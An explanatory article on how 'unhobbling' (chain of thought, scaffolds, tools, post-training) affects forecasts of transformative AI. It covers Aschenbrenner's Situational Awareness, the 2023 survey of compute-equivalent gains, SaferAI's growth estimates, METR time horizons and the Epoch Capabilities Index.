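# Unhobbling and AI timelines: how removing limits on existing models changes forecasts of transformative AI

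## What unhobbling is and the three ways it can move a forecast

Unhobbling is the removal of a specific limit that keeps an AI model from using abilities it largely has already. Aschenbrenner (2024) coined the word in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the coming decade of AI, and explained it with a comparison to solving hard mathematics problems. Someone who has to answer with the first thing that comes to mind will solve only the simplest of them. With scratch paper and some time, the same person can solve many of the rest without learning any new mathematics. Until a couple of years before the essays, people had mostly made language models answer immediately, and a small change of method let the models work through a problem in writing first.

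Unhobbling can affect forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Many forecasters extrapolate from the growth of computing power and the rate at which developers learn to use it better. If current models have large unused abilities, a change of method that takes few resources can improve them as much as a much bigger training run would, and the forecast date moves closer. The shift may be small, and sometimes the date does not change.

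### Training a model and running it

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but by default it only continues a text plausibly, which is often not what a user wants.

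In post-training, developers may train the base model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the training compute used to make it. Several limits apply at this stage. One is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which grew from about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) in OpenAI's GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another is having to answer without first working through the problem. A chain of thought, the written intermediate steps between question and answer, lets the model do that work but uses extra inference compute. A scaffold, also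 called a harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in repeated steps, so that it can run code, read the error message and try again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates chain of thought with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

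### Three sources of progress

Aschenbrenner divides progress into three parts, and the division is useful even for people who reject his conclusions.

The most visible part is more training compute, which has grown by roughly half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, according to the estimates Aschenbrenner used in 2024. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so 3x is about 0.5 OOM and 100x is 2 OOMs. The unit is convenient because successive gains can be added instead of multiplied.

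Progress also comes from more efficient training, in which a better architecture, better data or a better training recipe lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers combine hardware and efficiency in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute the old one did, a training run of the same size counts as ten times larger.

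How fast efficiency improves is very uncertain. Aschenbrenner put the rate at about 0.5 OOM a year. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a guess of about 1 OOM a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though its writer says his answer might change from one day to the next. His figure covers more than Aschenbrenner's because it includes reasoning models.

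Unhobbling, the third source, changes what people can get out of a base model, while efficiency gains produce a better base model for the same money. Unhobbling often takes only a fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Aschenbrenner's examples include post-training with human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows.

He also conceded that these gains are hard to measure in effective compute, and judged only that they were about as large as those from the other two sources. One attempt at a common unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as a given technique does. The Epoch AI essay collects many estimates of efficiency growth and finds that none fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. Forecasters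 therefore have weaker data on the third source than on the other two.

### Where the border blurs

The purest example of unhobbling is a prompt that asks a model to think step by step, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model itself unchanged. Reasoning models are harder to classify. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which makes them plan, check their work and correct mistakes much more dependably than a prompt alone could. This training removes a limit, but it requires additional compute, and the resulting models also use more compute when they run.

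The compute can then grow like any other input. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reports OpenAI's statement that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1. Any improvement from o1 to o3 that came from the extra compute is scaling, even if the step from ordinary models to o1 was unhobbling. How far such a model "had the ability already" is also debatable. Aschenbrenner himself thought that long-horizon reasoning would require a new kind of training to teach some extra skills, because the internet has very few records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work.

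Unhobbling also depends on pretraining. The Epoch AI essay suggests that post-training with human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. On this view, a model has to acquire an ability in pretraining before unhobbling can bring it out. If so, forecasters can't assume that a gain measured on one model will be the same on the next.

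Efficiency gains can also depend on scale, as experiments have shown. In one that the essay describes, the advantage of a modern transformer (the architecture behind current language models) over an older type of network grew from 6.3x to 26x as the training run became thirty times larger. Those runs were tiny by today's standards, so they are weak evidence of how much gains depend on scale at the frontier.

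The border region matters because more of the recent progress falls within it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A forecaster who uses an efficiency growth rate that already includes reasoning models, and then adds a bonus for unhobbling because reasoning models were such a large step, counts the same progress twice.

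### Two yardsticks

Effective compute is an input. To see how much ability it produces, analysts need a measure that stays useful for longer than a single test does. Two such measures are in wide use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In the original data, the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

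METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. A model does not succeed at every task below its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

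METR tests a model together with a scaffold, after post-training and with its chain of thought available, so the trend in time horizons already includes the effects of past unhobbling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's current flagship has a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without a written chain of thought. The same group had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the model came close to the ceiling of the test set, but it suggests that a limit can matter less as models improve, even if no one removes it.

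The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Single benchmarks are of little use over long periods, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. The index links them through models that have taken several of the same tests. In Epoch AI's method, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

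1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Only comparisons between models, or between slopes, are meaningful, and even these depend on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a 15-point step may not represent the same amount of intelligence everywhere on the scale. Both measures show faster progress from 2024 on, but according to the essay, a measurement flaw they share could explain this.

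### Three ways to move a date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is best given as a probability distribution, but a single date is enough to start explaining how unhobbling affects a timeline.

Suppose a milestone lies 5 OOMs of effective compute away and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. AI then reaches the milestone in five years. The distance is invented for illustration, but the growth rate is realistic. It matches the sum of Aschenbrenner's two trends, and Redwood Research puts overall progress at about 1.2 OOMs a year.

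A new technique may bring a **one-off gain**. If the gain is tenfold, 4 OOMs remain and the milestone arrives in year 4. Growth then continues at the same rate as before, so the milestone comes one year earlier however far away it was.

An unhobbling technique may instead bring **faster growth**, either by opening up a line of improvement that developers can keep pursuing or by speeding up research itself. At 1.5 OOMs a year, the same 5 OOMs take 3.3 years. The time saved increases with the distance to the milestone, so the one-off gain would save more time if the milestone were less than 3 OOMs away.

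Unhobbling may also supply a **necessary ability**. Some milestones may require something that effective compute does not provide on its own, such as memory that lasts from one week to the next. Suppose compute will be sufficient for a milestone in year 5. If the ability is missing until year 8, the milestone arrives in year 8, even if compute grows faster than expected. If researchers supply the ability in year 2, the milestone arrives in year 5, when there is enough compute. Supplying it in year 1 instead would not make the milestone arrive any earlier.

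The table applies the same assumptions to a nearer and a more distant milestone.

| Years until the milestone (illustrative) | 2 OOMs away | 5 OOMs away | 10 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1 OOM a year | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| One-off gain of 10x | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Growth of 1.5 OOMs a year | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Necessary ability missing until year 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Necessary ability supplied in year 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

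The milestone arrives when enough compute and every necessary ability are in place, so its date is the latest of their individual dates. Removing a limit early therefore moves the forecast only if that limit would have been the last to go. If one necessary ability is due in year 6 and another in year 8, solving the first tomorrow may lead to a valuable product, but the milestone still arrives in year 8. This rule is too strict, because abilities come in degrees and more compute may bring a missing one sooner. But it explains how two people can agree that an advance was large and disagree about whether it should shorten timelines.

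The effect is a little different when the forecast uses probabilities. A forecaster who gives even odds to the missing ability arriving in year 2 or year 8 splits her forecast for transformative AI evenly between year 5 and year 8. If she learns in year 2 that the ability has arrived, she can rule out the later date. Her average then moves a year and a half earlier, although her earliest date stays the same.

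A one-off gain and faster growth can be very hard to tell apart while they are happening. Suppose the same tenfold gain arrives gradually over two years. During that time, an observer would measure growth of 1.5 OOMs a year and, if she extended the trend, forecast the milestone for year 3.3. But after two years the gain runs out and growth falls back to 1 OOM a year, so the milestone arrives in year 4.

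This is close to a current dispute about the recent trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, reports that horizons have been growing about 10x a year, up from roughly 3x before 2024. Its author expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Developers can multiply reinforcement learning spending quickly only while it is a small share of the total budget; after that, it can grow little faster than the budget itself. The prediction is about METR's time horizons, and METR's 16-hour ceiling makes it difficult to check on that measure.

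For each case of unhobbling, a forecaster needs to know how large the gain was and whether it provided a one-off improvement, sped up growth, or supplied a necessary ability.

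## The 2023 survey that measured unhobbling in units of training compute

By 2023, researchers had published many papers on single techniques for improving a finished model's performance, but the gains were very hard to compare because each paper used benchmarks its authors had chosen. Ten more points on a mathematics benchmark is not the same amount of progress as ten more points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and some researchers instead reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to put such gains on one scale. It collected results for more than a dozen techniques and, where the data allowed, expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain.

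The survey's term for the techniques is "post-training enhancements", a category somewhat wider than unhobbling. It includes four weeks of fine-tuning on scientific papers, which probably also taught the model something new.

### From benchmark points to compute

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on some benchmark, and p* once the technique is added. If a model of the same family would need an estimated training compute of C′ to score p* without the technique, the gain is C′/C.

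The hard part is estimating C′. One way is to plot the scores of several plain models against the logarithm of their training compute and fit a straight line. The slope shows how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose it adds 10 points and the technique adds 7. On a logarithmic scale the technique is then worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase, so the gain is 10^0.7, or about 5x. More generally, if k times the compute adds S points and the technique adds Δ points, the gain is

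k^(Δ/S).

One of the real cases to which the survey applies this method is a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. One research group trained its verifier on human judgements of each step instead, and the score rose by about 8 points. Under the older method, a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

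Most papers tested too few models to fit a line. For these, the survey uses a cruder method: it compares a small model with the technique to a larger model that performs worse without it. The ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. When a paper had several such pairs on one benchmark, the survey normally used the highest ratio. This makes sense if the technique gives the same gain at every model size. Otherwise, the result is the gain at the most favourable size in the data.

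### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey's five categories are tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions and data generation.

Toolformer, an example of a tool enhancement, is a language model of 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On another set of questions, Davidson and colleagues could show a gain equivalent to only 7x the training compute, and on translation they found no significant gain, even though the model could use a translator.

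Chain of thought is the best-known prompting technique. The original experiments put a few worked examples with written reasoning into the prompt. On two sets of mathematics problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. That implies a gain equivalent to about 9x the training compute.

The survey's main numerical example of scaffolding is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a program that lets a model try several actions at each step, test the results, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute was used to train either model, but common estimates are that GPT-4 used ten times as much as GPT-3.5.

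Verification belongs to the category of choosing among solutions. A model writes 100 answers to a math problem, and a verifier picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. With a verifier, a small version of GPT-3 beat the full-size one, which took 26 times as much compute to train.

In the data category, one group had models write their own programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to see which worked, and fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This improved the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in training compute did. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline models had not been fine-tuned for programming.

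| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | about 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10x on programming | none | about 80x |
| Choosing among solutions | Verification | over 26x on mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200x |
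| Data generation | Self-written puzzles | over 22x on programming | about 0.04% | unchanged |

### What the gains cost, and what they are worth in years

Epoch AI, which took part in the survey and published a summary under the same title, puts the typical gain on relevant benchmarks at the equivalent of 5x to 30x more training compute. Every technique required less than 10% of pretraining compute as a one-time addition, and often less than 0.1%. Most techniques left inference compute unchanged. The summary says others raised it by up to about 100x, though the paper lists verification at 200x. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either up front or at inference.

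These figures cover only compute. The step-by-step verifier used about 0.001% of pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for it. At five seconds a label, that is more than a thousand hours of work.

A gain of 5x to 30x is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. If training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, the rate Aschenbrenner used, a typical enhancement is worth 1.4 to 3 years of compute growth. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's faster trend of 4.5x a year, or about 0.65 OOM, which reduces this to roughly 1.1 to 2.3 years. If we instead use effective compute, growing by 1 OOM a year, the enhancement is worth only 0.7 to 1.5 years of growth.

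### Why those years do not come straight off a timeline

This can't be subtracted from a forecast date for transformative AI, because a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. Extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, is an extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 3,900x when human judges rated how well it followed instructions, which is what the training had optimised. The gain was above 130x on three standard language benchmarks, and there was little or none on many others.

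The unit can also exaggerate an improvement when extra compute does little to raise a benchmark score. In the worked example, 10x compute added 10 points, so a 7-point improvement was worth 5x. If 10x compute had added only 2 points, the same 7 points would be worth 10^3.5, or more than 3,000x, even though the technique would be no better.

Something like this seems to have happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers. Using a straight-line fit, the estimated gain from fine-tuning is about 5x on two easier benchmarks and 1,700x on MATH, a harder one. Adding majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer, raises the estimate for MATH to 1.2 million x. That is about 6 OOMs, or twelve years of compute growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. The survey describes some of these estimates as implausibly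 high and suggests that a straight line may not describe how the scores scale.

Some techniques can't be measured in training compute. A bare language model can't play Minecraft or carry out a chemical synthesis, however much compute went into training it. There is no C′ to estimate in such cases, so the survey gives no figure for many scaffolds. This gap is a problem for forecasting because these scaffolds may supply an ability that a milestone requires, and a forecaster can't describe such an advance as a number of OOMs.

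The gains also may not multiply when techniques are combined. The product of the five lower bounds in the table is about a million, but it is implausible that using all five techniques on one task would match a training run a million times larger. Several of the techniques overlap. For example, a model that checks its answers inside a scaffold has less to gain from a separate verifier. Davidson and colleagues suspect strongly diminishing returns, but they found few papers that tested techniques both separately and together.

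The measured gain also depends on the model's size and quality. The estimate of 9x for chain of thought came from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without the technique, so the gain would have looked smaller. The survey therefore includes a second estimate, based on newer models from the AI developer Anthropic, in which chain of thought was worth only 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight benchmarks. (On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which makes the calculation meaningless.) At 0.5 OOM a year, the revised gain is worth between two and seven months, whereas 9x is worth almost two years.

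The drop is due partly to better training and partly to the new benchmarks, which involved less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most. Gains sometimes grow as models improve. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and larger models often get more from chain of thought than smaller ones. The survey measured each technique at one scale and avoided extrapolating to larger models. METR later ran its own tests on GPT-4 with better scaffolds, and Epoch AI applied the compute-equivalent gain to the reasoning model o1.

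The survey included no new experiments, so all its estimates come from scores that other people had published. Researchers who propose a technique have reason to test it where it does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison if a smaller model using their technique beats it. Even the baseline scores vary between papers. Lifland, Becker and Campos, who extended the survey in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, found four papers that had tested plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, with results of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is clearly above the first three results and level with the fourth. The developers of LATS also told them that it uses about 168 times the compute of a single answer, twice the survey's estimate.

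Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider them informative as a group. They conclude that enhancements can cheaply deliver what would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining. But averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, and favourable benchmarks and undertrained baselines both inflate the numbers. On the other hand, many of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gains may be larger. For the one technique they estimated twice, the second estimate was far lower than the first. Although this is only one case, it is a reason to treat 5x to 30x as the gain on tasks that suit a technique, and to expect less on tasks in general.

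### From a list of gains to a growth rate

Even a perfect list of past gains would not show whether gains will continue. Davidson and colleagues expected enhancements to keep improving, but thought some gains were probably one-offs. Majority voting, for example, is an obvious idea, and there may not be a much better way to pick an answer. They saw more room for progress in tools, agent designs and data that models generate themselves. Researchers had already improved on one earlier enhancement, as step-by-step feedback added an 8x gain on top of ordinary verification. Because a model can become more capable after its release, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, in which developers adopt protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

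The right size for the buffer depends on the rate of improvement. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this rate in March 2024 for SaferAI, which works on risk assessments of frontier models. They asked how much more capable a model becomes in the years after someone leaks or publishes its weights, if only the enhancements to it improve.

They began by scaling each gain down to a hypothetical average task. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, had a gain of about 20x on question answering. They judged that it would help with about two of the five kinds of task they cared about, so they multiplied the gain by two fifths and recorded it as 8x.

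They then combined techniques within each category, discounting for overlap. Toolformer gave a gain of about 7x on the average task, but it overlapped heavily with earlier browsing and retrieval tools, which together gave 9x. They therefore raised the 7x to the power 0.3, which reduced it to 1.8x, and multiplied this by 9x to get about 16x for tools as a whole. They chose the exponents for these discounts by judgement.

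To combine the five categories, they ranked them from largest gain to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

If M were 1, the gains would multiply, and if it were 0, only the largest would count. The category totals for late 2023 were 169x for data, 161x for choosing among solutions, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolding and 16x for tools. Multiplying them gives almost 1,000,000,000x, while the formula gives about 45,000x.

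The plotted total grew by about 1 OOM a year. This result depends heavily on M, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. If M is 0.3, the rate falls to 0.6 OOM a year, and if M is 0.8, it rises to 1.6. They consider that whole range defensible and asked readers not to take the figure too seriously.

The total of 45,000x is larger than the roughly 10,000x gap in raw training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Yet Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Part of the growth came from spending more inference compute, as with the newer scaffolds, and would have been slower on a fixed budget. They thought that enhancements missing from their data might roughly offset this. By the end of the project, they had concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, especially over long periods. They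 recommended experiments that keep the base model fixed, try many combinations of techniques and track the scores directly.

A year later, Lifland himself listed the result as about 10x a year, to be taken "very lightly", in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, 2025). His own estimate for all software progress, including enhancements, was about 6.3x a year, which is lower than the earlier figure for enhancements alone. He used his estimate in an update of the timelines forecast for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

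MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a lower rate for enhancements in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that training compute grows by 4.5x a year and training efficiency by 3x, which multiply to 13.5x. Enhancements multiply this by another 3x, for a total of about 40x a year, which they cautiously report as "more than 30x".

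They cite Davidson and colleagues to show what such enhancements are, but the 3x comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the calculation, which multiplies 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for enhancements to get 35x a year. Anthropic calls the 3x an "informal estimate". It needed the total to define a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and a rough figure was enough for that. The policy also requires new tests after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, using calendar time because Anthropic has no metric yet for their impact.

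MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nearly all the enhancements in the survey date from 2022 and 2023. Two years is too short a period to tell whether these techniques were the start of a steady trend or a backlog that researchers cleared once models were good enough to benefit from them.

The choice of rate greatly affects a forecast. The table shows this for a milestone 5 OOMs away, assuming that compute and training efficiency together contribute 1 OOM a year.

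| Assumed contribution of enhancements | Total growth, OOMs a year | Years until the milestone (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 3x a year (Anthropic's informal estimate) | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 OOM a year (SaferAI, low) | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 OOM a year (SaferAI, central) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.6 OOMs a year (SaferAI, high) | 2.6 | 1.9 |

These dates hold only if the enhancements continue at the same rate for the whole period, help as much with the milestone as with the benchmarks, and are not already partly counted in the efficiency estimate.

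MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rely much on the survey's figure. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply would grow by at least 25x a year once it matches that of human researchers, and mention that enhancements would raise this to 75x. But they leave enhancements out of their conservative projection for the coming decade. They multiply only training compute, training efficiency and inference compute, and still get a hundred-billion-fold increase in AI research effort.

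## The 2024 forecast that made unhobbling a third driver of progress

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on enhancements, while MacAskill and Moorhouse could leave them out of their projection and still reach their conclusion. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he cites the survey's 5x to 30x gains and makes unhobbling a third driver of progress, alongside compute and training efficiency. He argues that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI (artificial general intelligence). Robotics and other fields might take longer, but he expects automated AI researchers to solve the remaining problems.

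### The sum without unhobbling

Aschenbrenner measures the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and asks whether the same jump will happen again. In 2019, GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences and could barely count to five, and he compares it to a preschooler. He compares GPT-4, which in 2023 could write and debug code and solve competition mathematics, to a smart high-school student.

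| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Training efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (outside the sum) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months (about 130,000 minutes) to train, a leading developer in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

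Aschenbrenner's best guess of about 5 OOMs is a little higher than the underlying trends imply. Compute and efficiency each grow by about 0.5 OOM a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs in four years. He expected about 2 OOMs from efficiency, so compute would have to supply about 3. He considered 2 OOMs of compute very likely, with a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, but 3 OOMs only plausible, with a cluster costing more than $100 billion. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives almost five years instead of four, which would close most of the gap.

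The date for AGI comes from the school comparison: if 5 OOMs of effective compute took models from preschool to high school level, another 5 should take them to expert level. The sum itself doesn't show how much effective compute AGI requires. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a Lawfare critique, Kannegieter (2024) rejects the comparison, arguing that the abilities of models and students are too different to put on one scale. High-school students can learn to drive, and people can trust them not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most students can't, yet it failed at arithmetic with long numbers.

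Aschenbrenner admits that comparing GPT-4 to a high-school student is flawed and that the model's abilities are uneven. But he attributes most of its weaknesses to hobbling and believes the raw intelligence is mostly there. GPT-4 counts as a high-school student only if its failures come from removable limits, so the forecast depends on unhobbling even before applying it to future models. Critics object that a defender can blame any failure on hobbling. The claim can still be tested, because if a small change of method makes the same base model succeed, the ability was there, and if many such changes fail, it probably wasn't.

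### Six past steps and five remaining limits

Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence comes from a set of METR's tasks for agents. The base model of GPT-4 scored 5% on them. The version that OpenAI first released, after post-training, scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised the score to nearly 40%.

He lists six past steps in all:

- **Human feedback** made a small model as popular with human raters as an untreated model more than 100 times larger.
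- **Chain of thought** was worth more than 10x effective compute on mathematics and reasoning.
- **Scaffolding** from Devin, an early software agent, raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from about 2% to between 14% and 23%.
- **Tools** let ChatGPT browse the web and run some code.
- **Longer context** let Gemini 1.5 Pro learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt.
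- **Later post-training** raised GPT-4 from about 50% to 72% on the MATH benchmark.

These numbers can't be combined into a growth rate because they measure different things on different tasks. Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest of the three drivers to quantify. The figure for chain of thought was also probably too high for newer models, as Davidson and colleagues' second estimate suggests.

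In June 2024 he saw five limits that developers had yet to remove. Models had no long-term memory. They couldn't use a computer, apart from a few tools. They mostly didn't think before they answered, so an essay they wrote was like a person's first stream of consciousness. They could hold only short exchanges, whereas a colleague might go away for a week, try several approaches, consult other people and come back with a report. And they knew very little about the user's company or work.

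Three ingredients would remove these limits and turn the chatbot into what he calls a "drop-in remote worker".

The first is onboarding. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Such a person isn't very useful on the first day but is after a month. A model with a very long context window might get the same benefit by taking in the documents, message history and code all at once.

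He thought computer use was the most straightforward ingredient. A model that understands both text and images could use a computer as a person does, joining video calls, writing emails, editing shared documents and using programming tools.

The remaining ingredient is test-time compute, also called inference compute, and it is the only one whose gain he calculated. With all three, an AI could join a company like a new remote employee and complete projects that take a person weeks. He thought this would probably require a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one.

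### From hundreds of tokens to millions

Aschenbrenner guesses that a person's inner monologue runs at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of thinking is 240,000 tokens. This lets him convert the length of a model's chain of thought into human working time.

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human working time | Increase over 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | none |
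| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

He estimated that in 2024, GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently before it got stuck or went off course. Longer context windows had mainly helped models read more, but models still couldn't produce long stretches of useful work. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions would be an increase of four orders of magnitude.

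To convert this into training compute, he used a study of the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021) trained many Hex players with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The program uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it searches ahead from the current position. Training the network more or searching more before each move can make a player stronger.

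On a 9-by-9 board, Jones found that 10 times more training could replace about 15 times more search. Since 15x is about 1.2 OOMs, the exchange rate is 1.2 OOMs at test time for 1 OOM in training. Aschenbrenner applies it to language models:

4 OOMs ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training compute.

He rounds this to 3 OOMs, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He doesn't include it in his sum of 5 OOMs by the end of 2027, and adding it would bring the total to 8. At growth of 1 OOM a year, a one-off gain of 3 OOMs would bring a milestone three years closer if compute was the limiting factor.

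### How far the exchange rate carries beyond Hex

The calculation relies on an increase of 4 OOMs, but Jones tested a range of only about 2.7. He varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes, or positions examined, and the gains flattened towards the top. He found that performance changes predictably with board size, so results from small games can help predict those from larger ones. But he cautioned that such smooth scaling may be unique to Hex.

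Hex is unusually well suited to search because the rules specify exactly which position follows each move, and every game ends in a win or a loss. A researcher choosing an experiment has no exact simulator of this kind and may take months to find out that the choice was wrong. Aschenbrenner cites AlphaGo, the Go program, as a model for getting past human data, but Kannegieter objects that most tasks given to language models lack a clear criterion for reward. Mathematics and programming are closer to Hex because a computer can check many of the answers, so the exchange rate is more likely to hold there than in management or experimental science.

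The Hex players could also already search, and Jones measured how much they gained from searching more. GPT-4 couldn't yet make good use of a million tokens. His result may help forecasters estimate how much a language model will gain once it has this ability, but they can't use it to predict when that will happen.

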